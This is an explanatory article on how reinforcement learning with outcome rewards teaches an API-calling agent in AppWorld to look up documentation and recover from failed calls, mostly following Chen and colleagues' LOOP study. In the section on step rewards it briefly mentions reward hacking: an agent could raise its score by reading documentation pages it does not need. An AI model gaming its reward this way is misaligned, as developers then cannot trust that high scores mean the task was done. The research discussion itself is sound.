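# How reinforcement learning teaches API-calling language-model agents to read documentation and recover from errors

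## Agents that call APIs and how reward trains them

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Many agents act by calling an API, a set of functions through which a program reads or changes the data in an application. With a payment API, for instance, an agent can look up a debt and pay it. The agent's environment is the software it acts on, which executes the calls and returns results or error messages. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the prompt and tools and runs the model's actions.

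To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers have it attempt tasks, score the attempts with a program, and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Often the score depends only on the state in which the agent left the task. Even so, agents trained this way can learn to read a function's documentation before calling it, to stop inventing missing values, and to persist after a call fails. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) reported these changes in an agent they trained at Apple.

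### One task, turn by turn

Their agent worked in AppWorld, a simulated world that Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024. It has nine everyday apps, including imitations of Venmo (an American payment service), Spotify, Amazon and a phone. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a Venmo reminder to every roommate who has left a payment request unanswered for 30 days or more. The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python code, which the environment runs. One action and the environment's response make up a turn. A rollout is a complete attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent finishes or is cut off.

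The steps below follow Chen and colleagues' summary of a successful rollout, except for the failed call and its repair, which come from their transcripts of a similar task. In that task, the agent has to "like" the Venmo transactions of the user's roommates.

The agent begins with a documentation lookup, a call that returns the description of an app or function. The first lookup returns a list of Venmo's functions with a line about each. Another lookup, for the `login` function, shows that the username is the account's email address. The agent fetches the password from a helper app that holds the user's credentials, logs in, and receives an access token, a long string that later Venmo calls must include. It then calls `show_sent_payment_requests` and gets the payment requests the user has sent.

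Next, the agent needs to identify the roommates from the phone app's contact list. If it calls `phone.search_contacts(query="roommate")` immediately, the call fails with error code 401 and a message that the access token is missing, invalid or expired. The agent has not logged in to the phone app, and its Venmo login does not work there.

The agent fixes the error in four turns. It looks up `search_contacts` and finds that the function requires an `access_token` from the phone app's own login. It then looks up that login function and finds that the username is a phone number, not an email address. It logs in with the number, then repeats the search with the new token and receives the contacts listed as roommates. This is error recovery, which means getting a failed step to work, or finding a valid alternative, after the environment reports an error. The agent then looks up `remind_payment_request`,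 picks out the old requests to the roommates, calls the function for each one, and marks the task as complete.

Most documentation lookups use up a turn, and the harness limits the number of turns in a rollout. Chen and colleagues set this interaction budget at 40 turns in training and 50 in testing. A rollout that runs out of turns counts as a failure.

### Why guessing fails in a large API

The alternative to a lookup is a guess. A language model has seen a great deal of code, so its guesses tend to look right, but AppWorld offers many ways to be slightly wrong. Its nine apps had 457 functions and 1,470 parameters when Chen and colleagues trained their agent, and a single function could take as many as 17. (The number of functions has since grown to about 475, by the count of Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, a later benchmark built on the same apps.)

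Some wrong guesses produce an error. In one of the Apple transcripts, the agent called `show_account_credentials`, which does not exist; the real function is `show_account_passwords`. Agents can also guess parameters wrongly. *RefCon* (2026), which presents a method for giving agents notes drawn from earlier attempts, describes an agent that tried to send money on Venmo using the parameter `receiver_phone`, but the function takes `receiver_email`. The note from that attempt was to check the documentation for required parameters.

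Other wrong guesses produce no error, and these are harder to repair. In the rollout where the Apple agent called the non-existent `show_account_credentials`, it also assumed that the user's roommates were the user's Venmo friends. The call that lists friends ran without error, and the agent went on to like transactions based on its results, because none of the environment's responses gave it a reason to reconsider the assumption.

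The risk of guessing wrong grows with the number of functions a task requires. *TabAgent* (2026) reports that tasks in AppWorld's normal test set involve an average of 8.2 different functions and 42.5 calls, with a maximum of 244 calls. (There can be more calls than turns because one piece of code can call a function many times in a loop.) If an agent had a 90% chance of guessing each function's usage correctly, and the guesses were independent, it would get eight functions right on the first try only 43% of the time.

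### AppWorld's state, tasks and scores

AppWorld is stateful, meaning that the agent's actions in one turn affect what it finds in the next. If it sends money by mistake, for example, the transfer remains in place. The state consists of a database with the contents of all the apps, plus the variables that the agent's code has created in the Python interpreter. It can reach 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), while a rollout in the Apple study used up to 32,000. The agent therefore cannot read everything and has to query for what it needs.

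The tasks come from 250 scenarios. A scenario is a template, such as buying a shirt of a given colour and size, and each yields three tasks with different details. As Chen, Trivedi and colleagues explain, a scenario includes a setup program that prepares the database, an evaluation program that checks the result, and a solution program that proves the task solvable. *HyperAgent* (2026) gives the division into four sets:

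| Set | Scenarios | Tasks | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 35 | 105 | Training |
| Dev | 20 | 60 | Choosing between versions of a model |
| Test-Normal | 56 | 168 | Final test |
| Test-Challenge | 139 | 417 | Final test, with longer tasks and some apps absent from training |

In practice, the training and development sets are smaller. Chen and colleagues found only 90 training and 57 development tasks available, and *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) gives the same figures. That study trained on both sets, whereas Chen and colleagues trained on 72 tasks and kept the development set for choosing a model. Results from different AppWorld papers therefore do not always come from models trained on the same tasks.

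Each task has unit tests, small programs that each check one condition. The tests compare the database before and after the rollout to check that the agent made the changes the user wanted and no others. In the reminder task, for example, an agent fails if it reminds all the right roommates and one other person. If the user asked a question, the tests also compare the agent's answer with the correct one. The tests do not prescribe how the agent completes the task, because a task may have several valid solutions.

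Task goal completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every test. Scenario goal completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which it completes all three tasks. *SkillForge* (2026) describes SGC as a measure of whether the agent performs consistently across variations of the same scenario. In *AppWorld-UL*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% TGC and 70.6% SGC on original AppWorld tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have completed all three tasks in about 62% of scenarios. The higher actual SGC means that the failures were concentrated in certain scenarios.

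*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, describes the other relevant benchmark, BFCL, as a test of whether models call functions correctly and abstain when they should. Its third version added multi-turn tasks, and its fourth added web search and memory, according to the project's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

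Developers have two main ways to change how a model behaves in such an environment. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example rollouts or solutions, which makes it more likely to produce the same text in the same place. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the right actions. In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe describes training as alternating between having the current model attempt each task several times and updating the model according to how the attempts scored. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment, so one rollout's mistakes cannot affect another. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability.

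A model can imitate documentation lookups and error recovery only if its examples contain them. Chen and colleagues turned AppWorld's solution programs into example rollouts and fine-tuned a model on them. Every step in the examples succeeded, so the model never saw a failed call or a repair. Some solutions also relied on facts about the database that an agent could only have learned by looking them up. The fine-tuned model memorised the training solutions, and its completion rate on Test-Normal tasks fell from 39.2% to 6.2%. This was the least favourable case for imitation, since examples from a competent agent that included its lookups and recoveries could teach those habits directly.

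*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found a similar contrast outside API calling, on tasks that included visual navigation. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise. The models still needed some fine-tuning first, to make their output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

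Many developers combine the two for that reason. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), on agents that use chemistry tools, reports that reinforcement learning alone was slow to teach the format of a tool call, and that a short round of fine-tuning beforehand helped at least as much as the reinforcement learning. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026) also found that training on BFCL tasks was much more stable after fine-tuning. But Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, skipped this stage and still reached the top of AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. Their model had 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the BFCL study analysed models with under two billion, so perhaps the larger model had less to learn about format.

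If a model shows a habit after both stages of training, either stage could have produced it. "Base model" here therefore means the model just before the reinforcement learning under study, whatever training it had already received.

### Rewarding the outcome or each step

An outcome reward is a score given only at the end of a rollout, based on the state the agent left behind. AppWorld's unit tests can supply this score, but researchers convert the test results into a number in different ways. Chen and colleagues used the fraction passed, so a rollout that passes *k* of *M* tests gets *k*/*M*. Pu and colleagues gave 1 for passing all *M* tests and 0 for anything less. In one rollout from the Apple study, the agent had to download the songs in the user's Spotify library that the user had liked, but it downloaded every liked song, including those outside the library. It passed four of six tests,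 which gives a reward of 0.67 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Pu and colleagues preferred the stricter rule because partial credit can reward progress on a wrong approach.

Either rule scores the rollout as a whole. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that the usual methods give every step the same credit, whether it is a useful lookup or a careless guess. A step reward instead scores individual actions. It might come from a second model trained to judge steps, or from running several continuations from a given point to see how they turn out. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counted 56 core methods for dividing credit in this way, published between January 2024 and July 2026.

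Step rewards give more guidance, but they also give the agent something other than the task to maximise. *My FAULT* warns that learned step rewards invite reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. An agent rewarded for each documentation lookup could increase its reward by reading pages it did not need. Penalising errors can also fail to help. Wolfe describes an experiment called ToRL, in which models learned to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Subtracting reward for code that would not run brought no improvement, and the researchers suspected that it made the model too cautious.

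If developers reward lookups directly, an increase in lookups needs little explanation. The cases of interest here are those in which they did not.

### The question

"Early" and "late" can refer to how many updates the model has had in training or how many turns have passed in a rollout. Chen and colleagues compare early and late training, using rollouts from updates 38 and 530. An agent late in training may well do most of its reading early in the rollout.

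AppWorld's tests don't check whether the agent opened documentation or how many of its calls failed. An agent that guesses correctly earns the same reward as one that looks up the answer, and the lookup usually uses a turn. Yet training with this reward changed how the Apple agent handled both documentation and errors. It looked up function documentation about 1.6 times as often as the base model and gave up on failed calls about a third as often.

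## Why rewarding finished tasks can teach an agent to read documentation

An outcome reward can change how often an agent reads documentation because the training update applies to everything the agent wrote during a rollout. If rollouts that include a lookup tend to score higher than others on the same task, the update makes lookups more likely, along with whatever else those rollouts have in common. This can happen even if the scoring program doesn't detect lookups.

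### From six scores to six advantages

LOOP, the training method of Chen and colleagues, picks 40 tasks at random in each iteration and has the current model attempt each one six times, for a total of 240 rollouts. All six attempts at a task start from the same instruction and database. They differ because the model samples each token at random from its own probabilities, so one attempt may open a function's documentation while another calls the function directly.

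After the tests score the rollouts, LOOP computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the other attempts at the same task. Comparing attempts within a task removes the effect of the task's difficulty. A reward of 0.6 is good if the other attempts got 0.2 but poor if they got 1.

LOOP uses the leave-one-out rule, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from the reward of the rollout in question. If *K* is the number of rollouts and *R* the reward of one of them, an equivalent formula is:

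*A* = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (*R* − mean *R*)

Kool and colleagues proposed the rule in 2019. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models trained on human feedback, where it outperformed more complicated methods.

Suppose six attempts at a task earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and three of them include a documentation lookup. The mean reward is 0.6 and *K*/(*K* − 1) is 1.2, which gives these advantages:

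| Rollout | Looked up documentation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | +0.48 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | +0.48 |
| 3 | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 5 | No | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 6 | No | 0.2 | −0.48 |

The rollouts with a lookup have an average advantage of +0.24, and those without one average −0.24. The update therefore makes lookups more likely overall, even though it discourages the lookup in rollout 4. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the averages would be +0.4 and −0.4.

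GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used alternative, also divides each rollout's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example the standard deviation is 0.31, so the advantages become 1.31, 1.31, 0, −0.65, −0.65 and −1.31. The division preserves their order but changes how much each task counts relative to others. If five attempts at a second task earn 1 and the sixth earns 0.8, the leave-one-out rule gives the sixth attempt an advantage of −0.2. GRPO gives it −2.24, which is larger in magnitude than any of its advantages for the first task.

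Chen and colleagues suspected that this emphasis on nearly uniform groups was harmful because the model learns more from tasks it solves only some of the time. Adding the division to LOOP lowered its completion rate on Test-Normal by about nine percentage points.

### How the update reaches the lookup

The update adjusts the model's parameters to make each token the agent wrote in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. All of these tokens get the same advantage, including the agent's reasoning about what to do next, the lookup, and the calls that follow.

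LOOP leaves tokens that came from the environment, such as error messages and documentation text, out of the training update because the agent did not choose them. The model is therefore not directly trained to recite the documentation, but the text is still in its context when it writes its next call. When the update makes a correct call more probable, it does so in a context that includes the function's description. The same positive advantage can thus strengthen both opening the documentation and applying it.

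Generating rollouts is slow, so LOOP makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the rollouts, and repeated updates could carry it too far on old evidence. LOOP limits this with a technique from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each token, let *r* be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The quantity that LOOP maximises for that token is:

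min(*r* × *A*, *A* + ε|*A*|)

LOOP averages this over all the tokens the agent wrote in the rollout. The constant ε sets the limit; Pu and colleagues, for example, used 0.2. If a lookup token has an advantage of +0.48, the first term grows as the token becomes more probable and *r* rises from 1. Once *r* passes 1.2, the second term is smaller and stays at 0.576, so making the token more probable brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, making the token less probable brings no further gain once *r* falls below 0.8.

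The limit applies to each token separately. Some methods instead apply it to the product of all the token ratios in a rollout. If 1,000 tokens each became 0.1% more probable, that product would be about 2.7, well past the limit, and the whole rollout would stop contributing to training. With separate limits, all of those tokens could still be adjusted, including the few that make up the lookup. Chen and colleagues found that training was unstable when they applied the limit to whole turns or whole rollouts.

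### When a tool habit grows

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derived a formula for how fast a tool habit should grow or shrink under an outcome reward. They divide rollouts into those that use a tool at least once and those that do not. Let *I* be the share of rollouts that use the tool, *C* the success rate of those rollouts, and *D* the success rate of the rest. In an idealised form of training, each possible rollout becomes more probable at a rate proportional to its reward minus the average reward. The share of tool-using rollouts then changes at the rate:

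*I* × (1 − *I*) × (*C* − *D*)

Tool-using rollouts as a group grow at a rate of *I* times the difference between *C* and the average success rate. That average is *I* × *C* + (1 − *I*) × *D*, so the difference is (1 − *I*) × (*C* − *D*).

The formula predicts that documentation lookups will become more common whenever rollouts with a lookup succeed more often than rollouts without one. It also predicts that a rare habit will grow slowly at first. For the same difference in success, a habit found in half of all rollouts grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%, and a habit that never occurs does not grow at all. The formula assumes unlimited samples and a model that can change the probability of each rollout independently. Real training meets neither condition, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

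Hu and colleagues also trained models that answer questions about images and can zoom in or run code. They fine-tuned three copies of one model on demonstrations with different numbers of tool calls, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, tool access barely changed the accuracy of the copy trained on one call per demonstration, but it lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on four or more by 20 points. During reinforcement learning, tool use rose from 68% to 75% of questions in the first of these two copies and fell from 51% to 5% in the second.

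This fits the formula, although accuracy with and without access to the tools only roughly approximates *C* and *D*, since a model with access may not use them. The demonstrations also differed in how much reasoning came before each call, and Hu and colleagues think this difference affected how well the models used the tools.

### What a lookup is worth

The size of *C* − *D* for documentation depends on what the agent would have done without reading it. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) measures the value of a tool call by how much it changes the probability of finishing the task correctly. By this measure, a calculator is valuable for 347 × 28 but has no value for 2 + 2. Likewise, looking up a function has little value if the model already knows it, and a great deal if the model would otherwise guess wrong.

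In a hypothetical task with five unfamiliar calls, one wrong call makes the rollout fail. If the agent guesses each call correctly 60% of the time, it succeeds in 8% of rollouts (0.6 to the fifth power). If it reads the documentation each time and gets 95% of the calls right, it succeeds in 77%. A 70-point difference is easy to detect in training, even from a few rollouts.

Most of this benefit comes from reading consistently. An agent that looks up one function and guesses the other four raises its chance of success by less than 5 points, because any of the four guesses can still make the rollout fail. If it already looks up four functions, the fifth lookup adds about 29 points. The advantage of each additional lookup therefore grows as the agent's other calls become more reliable. This may help explain how training could make the occasional lookups of Chen and colleagues' early agent consistent.

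Lookups also have drawbacks. Each one uses a turn, which matters far more in a task that needs 38 of the 40 turns than in one that needs 15. The documentation also takes up space in the context and can distract the model. *Sophrosyne* (2026) found that agents querying databases inspected up to 65% more table descriptions than their queries required, and that the excess led to mistakes in the queries. If lookups prevent more successes than they produce, *C* − *D* is negative and training should reduce them.

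### When the agent can repair its mistakes

The invented task treats every wrong call as fatal, but an agent in AppWorld can often try again. Suppose that, after an error, the agent reads the function's documentation if it has not yet done so and retries once, with a 95% chance of success. Suppose also that some wrong calls run without an error, like the call that listed the user's Venmo friends instead of roommates, and that the agent never notices them. The chance of completing all five calls is then:

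| What happens after a wrong call | Guess first | Look up first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task fails | 8% | 77% | 70 points |
| An error always appears, and the agent retries once | 90% | 99% | 8 points |
| An error appears three times in four, and the agent retries once | 54% | 93% | 39 points |

If every mistake produces an error, guessing and then repairing works almost as well as reading the documentation first. It also takes slightly fewer turns, averaging about nine instead of ten, because the agent reads only after a guess fails. In such an environment, an outcome reward gives the agent little reason to read first. Reading first regains much of its advantage when some mistakes produce no error.

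The better an agent is at repairing errors, the less it gains from reading documentation to prevent them. If reading prevents most errors, the agent also has fewer chances to learn to repair them. But the two skills can support each other, since an agent often repairs a failed call by reading the documentation it had skipped.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a case in which training favoured trying again. After reinforcement learning with leave-one-out advantages, its agent made 41 tool calls per rollout, up from 31, and encountered 8.8 tool errors, up from 5.9. The proportion of calls that failed rose slightly, from 32% to 36%. The agent succeeded more often by working longer on each problem, although its calls did not become more accurate.

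### Why recovery often gets negative credit

Recovery is also difficult to teach because it can only occur in rollouts where something has already gone wrong, and those rollouts fail more often. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied this in models that solve mathematics problems by running code. All four models retried more often in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. When a rollout failed, the update discouraged every tool call in it, including retries that had worked.

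The study also derived that, under the version of GRPO it analysed, tool calls as a whole receive negative credit when failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most rollouts succeed. In one training run that showed this pattern, the model called tools about as often as before, but a falling share of its calls ran successfully. Its accuracy rose at first and then dropped below that of a model trained without tools.

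However, negative credit for recovery does not necessarily teach an agent to give up. Suppose the agent meets no error in half of its rollouts, and 90% of these succeed. In a quarter, it meets an error and repairs it, and 60% succeed. In the remaining quarter, it meets an error and gives up, and 10% succeed. The overall success rate is 62.5%, so the rollouts in which the agent repairs the error receive an average advantage of −0.025, while those in which it gives up receive −0.525.

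After an error, the agent can either repair the error or give up. The update discourages giving up 21 times as strongly as repairing, so repairing should become more likely relative to giving up. In general, subtracting the same amount from the reward of every option available at one point does not change, on average, which option training favours.

This holds only on average, and real updates use few samples. When an update makes a retry less probable, some of that probability can shift to text that appeared in no rollout, including malformed calls. This could be one reason the mathematics model kept calling tools while its calls became less reliable.

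The effect on recovery also depends on how the method weights long rollouts, because fixing errors adds turns. LOOP averages over the tokens in each rollout first, so each token in a long rollout counts for less. Pu and colleagues argue that this underweights long, successful rollouts in which the agent recovers from errors, so they weight all tokens in the batch equally. But *When Credit Turns Against Tools* found that equal weighting also gives long failures more influence. In 73.6% of batches, it turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. Equal weighting should therefore help recovery when long rollouts mostly succeed and harm it when they mostly fail.

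### Groups without a signal

Advantages depend on differences within a group. If all the rollouts of a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task teaches the model nothing in that iteration. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, Pu and colleagues calculate the probability that a group contains at least one success and one failure, which they call signal coverage. If each of *n* rollouts succeeds independently with probability *p*, it is:

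1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A task that the model solves 5% of the time gives a usable signal in 34% of groups of 8 rollouts and 81% of groups of 32. Reaching 90% would take groups of about 45. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 95% of the time gives a usable signal just as often. The model therefore tends to learn little from hard tasks early in training and from mastered tasks late in training. Chen and colleagues based the reward on the fraction of tests passed, which can differ between attempts even when every attempt fails the task.

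When a hard task does give a signal, a single rollout may supply most of it. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, one success in a group of 32 gets an advantage of about 5.6, while each failure gets about −0.18. The update therefore strongly encourages whatever the successful agent did, whether it read the documentation or made a lucky guess. A larger group is more likely to contain several successes that share the credit. Pu and colleagues tested group size directly and got much better results with 32 rollouts than with 8.

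For a particular habit to grow, rewards must be mixed and the habit must appear in successful rollouts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in an artificial world where an agent had to learn to switch to a different action after its own failures. Whether it learned this depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with the new action. When that number was above a threshold, the agent discovered the action and applied it across different rules. Otherwise, training reinforced what the agent already did.

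We can estimate the same count for lookups. Suppose a model looks up documentation in 2% of its rollouts and succeeds in half of those. With 40 groups of 6 rollouts per iteration, about 2.3 groups would contain a successful rollout with a lookup. If the lookup rate were only 0.05%, such a group would appear about once in 17 iterations. If the model never looked up documentation, training would have no lookups to reinforce, however useful the documentation might be.

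The Apple agent did not face this problem, since Chen and colleagues observed occasional lookups early in training. Developers can supply a missing habit through fine-tuning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) did this with backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is not working. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, both Llama and Qwen models improved substantially through reinforcement learning, which amplified the useful habits and suppressed others. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) used a similar approach for search agents. It generated ten rollouts per question with a stronger model and kept only those that showed all four target habits.

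### Credit for actions that did not help

Because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, the update rewards useless actions in successful rollouts and penalizes useful ones in failed rollouts. *TACO* (2026) notes that a model's code gets credit whenever the final answer is correct, even if running it didn't help. *TAPO* (2026) describes two rollouts that make identical tool calls but reach different answers, so a single training step both reinforces and discourages the same calls.

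If a useless action is equally common in successful and failed rollouts, these errors cancel out over many groups. For example, if an agent reads an irrelevant app's documentation once in a rollout with an advantage of +0.48 and once in one with −0.48, the net effect is zero. But useless actions often accompany useful ones. An agent that checks every function before calling it may also check functions it never calls, and both kinds of lookup will be more common in its successes. The reward then strengthens both, unless the unnecessary lookups use up turns that the task needs. *C* − *D* is the difference between rollouts with and without a habit, so it includes the effects of everything else that tends to accompany the habit.

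*AuTAgent* (2026) trained a model to choose tools for analysing audio and found that standard reinforcement learning without a penalty for unhelpful calls led to more redundant tool use and worse performance. Kumar and colleagues addressed the problem by training a critic, a part of the model that estimates the probability of success at each point in a rollout. The credit for a tool call is the change in that estimate. A search that finds the key fact gains credit even if the agent later misreads it, while an unnecessary search gains almost none. On questions their model could answer from memory, it used tools 53% less than a model trained with an earlier method, Search-R1 PPO, and was more accurate.

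Luck later in the rollout causes a related problem. *Critical-State RL*, a Salesforce study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), gives an example from BFCL in which a function the agent needs is unavailable until the next turn, so the correct response at the first turn is to make no call. Every rollout in one group did this, but some earned a reward of 1 and others 0 because of what happened afterwards. The differences in reward therefore carried no information about whether making no call was right.

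The Salesforce team measures how much information rewards carry about an action by dividing the variation in rewards into differences between the average rewards of different actions and differences among rollouts that took the same action. Only the first part helps the model choose between actions. The team estimates both parts by sampling several actions from the same point and continuing several times from each.

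This noise matters most when looking up documentation helps only a little. Suppose a lookup raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. Distinguishing that difference from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 800 rollouts with a lookup and 800 without, or roughly seven LOOP iterations. The 70-point difference in the earlier example would show up in a handful of rollouts. An outcome reward should therefore teach a habit much sooner if it often decides whether a task succeeds than if it helps only occasionally.

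*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes giving credit to individual turns as an open problem.

### When lookups should become less common

As training continues, a model may memorise the functions it uses often. The updates repeatedly make correct calls more probable, so the model may learn to write them without the documentation in its context, even though it is not trained on the documentation's text. The success rate without a lookup, *D*, then approaches the success rate with one, *C*.

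In the formula from Hu and colleagues, lookups stop increasing when the two rates are equal. They decline only if *D* exceeds *C*, which requires lookups to have a downside. In an API-calling task, the downside could be that they use up turns or add distracting text. An agent might therefore keep reading documentation it has already memorised if it has plenty of turns, but should stop if it has few.

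An agent that reads less as training continues has not necessarily become careless. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), a database agent explored less during training while its accuracy rose. It matters more whether an agent reads less everywhere or only where it already knows the answer. Kumar and colleagues trained a critic that learned to tell which questions the model could answer from memory and which required a tool, which suggests that a model can represent this difference. An agent that has learned it should skip the documentation for familiar functions but still read it for an app it did not see in training.

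## One agent before and after training: the AppWorld study

An outcome reward should make documentation lookups more common if they help an agent finish its tasks and the agent already makes some. Chen and colleagues provide figures to compare with this prediction. They counted their agent's lookups, errors and abandoned calls before and after training. They also compared reinforcement learning with several forms of imitation, and published transcripts from early and late in training.

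### Practice on 24 kinds of request

The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It could already write code and follow instructions but had not been trained in AppWorld.

The agent trained on 72 tasks from 24 scenarios, each a different kind of request. Chen and colleagues left out the hardest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, a decision that Pu and colleagues later disputed. The agent made six attempts at each selected task, and its reward was the fraction of unit tests it passed.

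LOOP (leave-one-out PPO) trains no critic, unlike standard PPO, and keeps only one copy of the language model in memory. As far as Chen and colleagues knew, nobody had reported using reinforcement learning to train an agent that works across several stateful apps by calling their APIs directly.

### Scores

The table gives task goal completion for the base model and for five ways of training it.

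| Training | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Imitating AppWorld's solution programs | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Expert iteration | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

LOOP raised the agent's score by 32 percentage points on Test-Normal and 25 on Test-Challenge, which includes apps not seen in training. The share of Test-Normal scenarios in which the agent completed all three tasks rose from 18.6% to 53.6%. On Test-Normal tasks, the trained agent also beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, by 9 points.

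The LOOP scores in the table are higher than the method's averages over three training runs, which were 66.4% on Test-Normal and 41.7% on Test-Challenge. Those averages are still far above the base model's scores. Other agents have since scored higher than both the table's figures and the averages. The 14-billion-parameter model of Pu and colleagues reached 86.9% on Test-Normal and 67.6% on Test-Challenge. They also list Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 83.9% on Test-Normal in a plain agent loop; the researchers who ran it had not trained it on AppWorld tasks.

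### Six measures of behaviour

Chen and colleagues compared the two models' rollouts on the development tasks, which the agent had not trained on, to see what had changed besides the scores.

| Behaviour | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation lookups | Calls to `show_api_doc` per rollout | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Execution errors | Errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Giving up | Share of failed API calls that the agent never later made successfully in the same rollout | 0.23 | 0.076 |
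| Several code cells at once | Share of turns | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Placeholder values | Uses of "dummy" per rollout | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| Assumptions | Uses of "assume" and related words per rollout | 0.68 | 0.024 |

The first measure covers only lookups of a single function, which use `show_api_doc`. It leaves out calls to `show_api_descriptions`, which lists an app's functions.

A code cell is a block of Python that the environment runs as a unit. An agent that writes several cells in one turn must write the later ones before seeing the results of the earlier ones. For example, it might log in, fetch a list and process the list in three cells, guessing the names of the list's fields. After training, the agent wrote several cells in one turn about a sixth as often.

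The two word counts are indirect measures of guessing. Agents write "dummy" when they fill in a placeholder, such as an invented password, and "assume" when they note in a comment that they are taking something for granted. At the reported rates, one pass over the 57 development tasks would contain about 39 uses of "assume" and 10 of "dummy" before training, and one or two of each by the end. With so few uses left, the exact size of either reduction means little, but both words clearly became less common.

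After training, the agent made errors less often and abandoned a smaller share of its failed calls, and these two changes compound. If each error involved one failed call, the base model abandoned about 5.3 calls per 100 turns and the trained model about 0.6.

### The same measures on the training tasks

Chen and colleagues also tracked these behaviours on the training tasks. Lookups doubled, a somewhat larger increase than on the development tasks. But uses of "assume" fell by only about 21%, from 1.94 to 1.54 per rollout, compared with 96% on the development tasks.

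This is surprising, because a habit that training suppresses should decline at least as much on the tasks the agent practised. One possible explanation is that many assumptions on the training tasks were correct. The agent practised the same 72 tasks repeatedly. If it correctly assumed that a list was in date order, the assumption did no harm, and the update reinforced the comment along with the rest of a successful rollout.

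The two sets of tasks may also differ in how often they give the model reason to use the word. Before training, the model already used it almost three times as often on the training tasks as on the development tasks, and a few tasks might account for most of the uses. The evidence that training taught the agent to avoid assumptions is weaker than the evidence that it taught the agent to look up more functions, since lookups rose by a similar factor on both sets.

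### The roommates task, early and late

The earlier examples of wrong guesses and a repaired call come from two rollouts of the same training task, in which the agent has to "like" the Venmo transactions of the user's roommates.

The wrong guesses come from update 38. The agent recovers from its call to the non-existent `show_account_credentials`, since its later Venmo calls run. But it treats every Venmo friend as a roommate and likes transactions on that basis. If one of those transactions involves only a friend who lives elsewhere, the rollout fails a test.

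The agent at update 530 corrects the earlier mistake by looking for the roommates in the phone app, which stores the user's relationship to each contact. It calls `search_contacts` before reading the function's documentation, and the call fails. It then takes the four turns described earlier to read the documentation, log in and repeat the search. With the results, it can match transactions to the user's actual roommates.

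Both agents guessed, and even after 530 updates, on a task from its own training set, the agent called an unfamiliar function before reading about it. The later agent differed in where it looked for the roommates and what it did after an error. These results match the earlier calculation, in which guessing first works almost as well as reading first as long as mistakes produce errors that the agent can repair. The early agent's worst mistake produced no error, so recovery skills could not have helped it.

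The late rollout could reflect a habit of checking assumptions, but it could also reflect knowledge that the phone app records who the roommates are. An agent that had repeatedly failed this task by using Venmo friends could learn that fact without becoming more careful in general. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which presents a method for improving an agent by adding notes to its prompt, prints a prompt that includes the same fact in a rule for splitting bills. The rule instructs the agent to find roommates by searching the phone contacts and to send payment requests only to roommates.

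### Imitating other people's solutions

Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the base model by imitation, which helps separate the effect of reward from that of extra practice. The simplest version, fine-tuning on AppWorld's solution programs, reduced the completion rate to 6.2%.

Those programs contain no failed calls and were written by people who already knew the apps and tasks. A program for the roommates task, for example, could go straight to the phone contacts without any step for working out where to look. A model that imitates such programs learns to write the next line without first looking up the information it needs. On a new task it lacks that information, so it writes a wrong line with no sign of uncertainty. The environment then returns an error message, and none of the training examples show how to respond to one.

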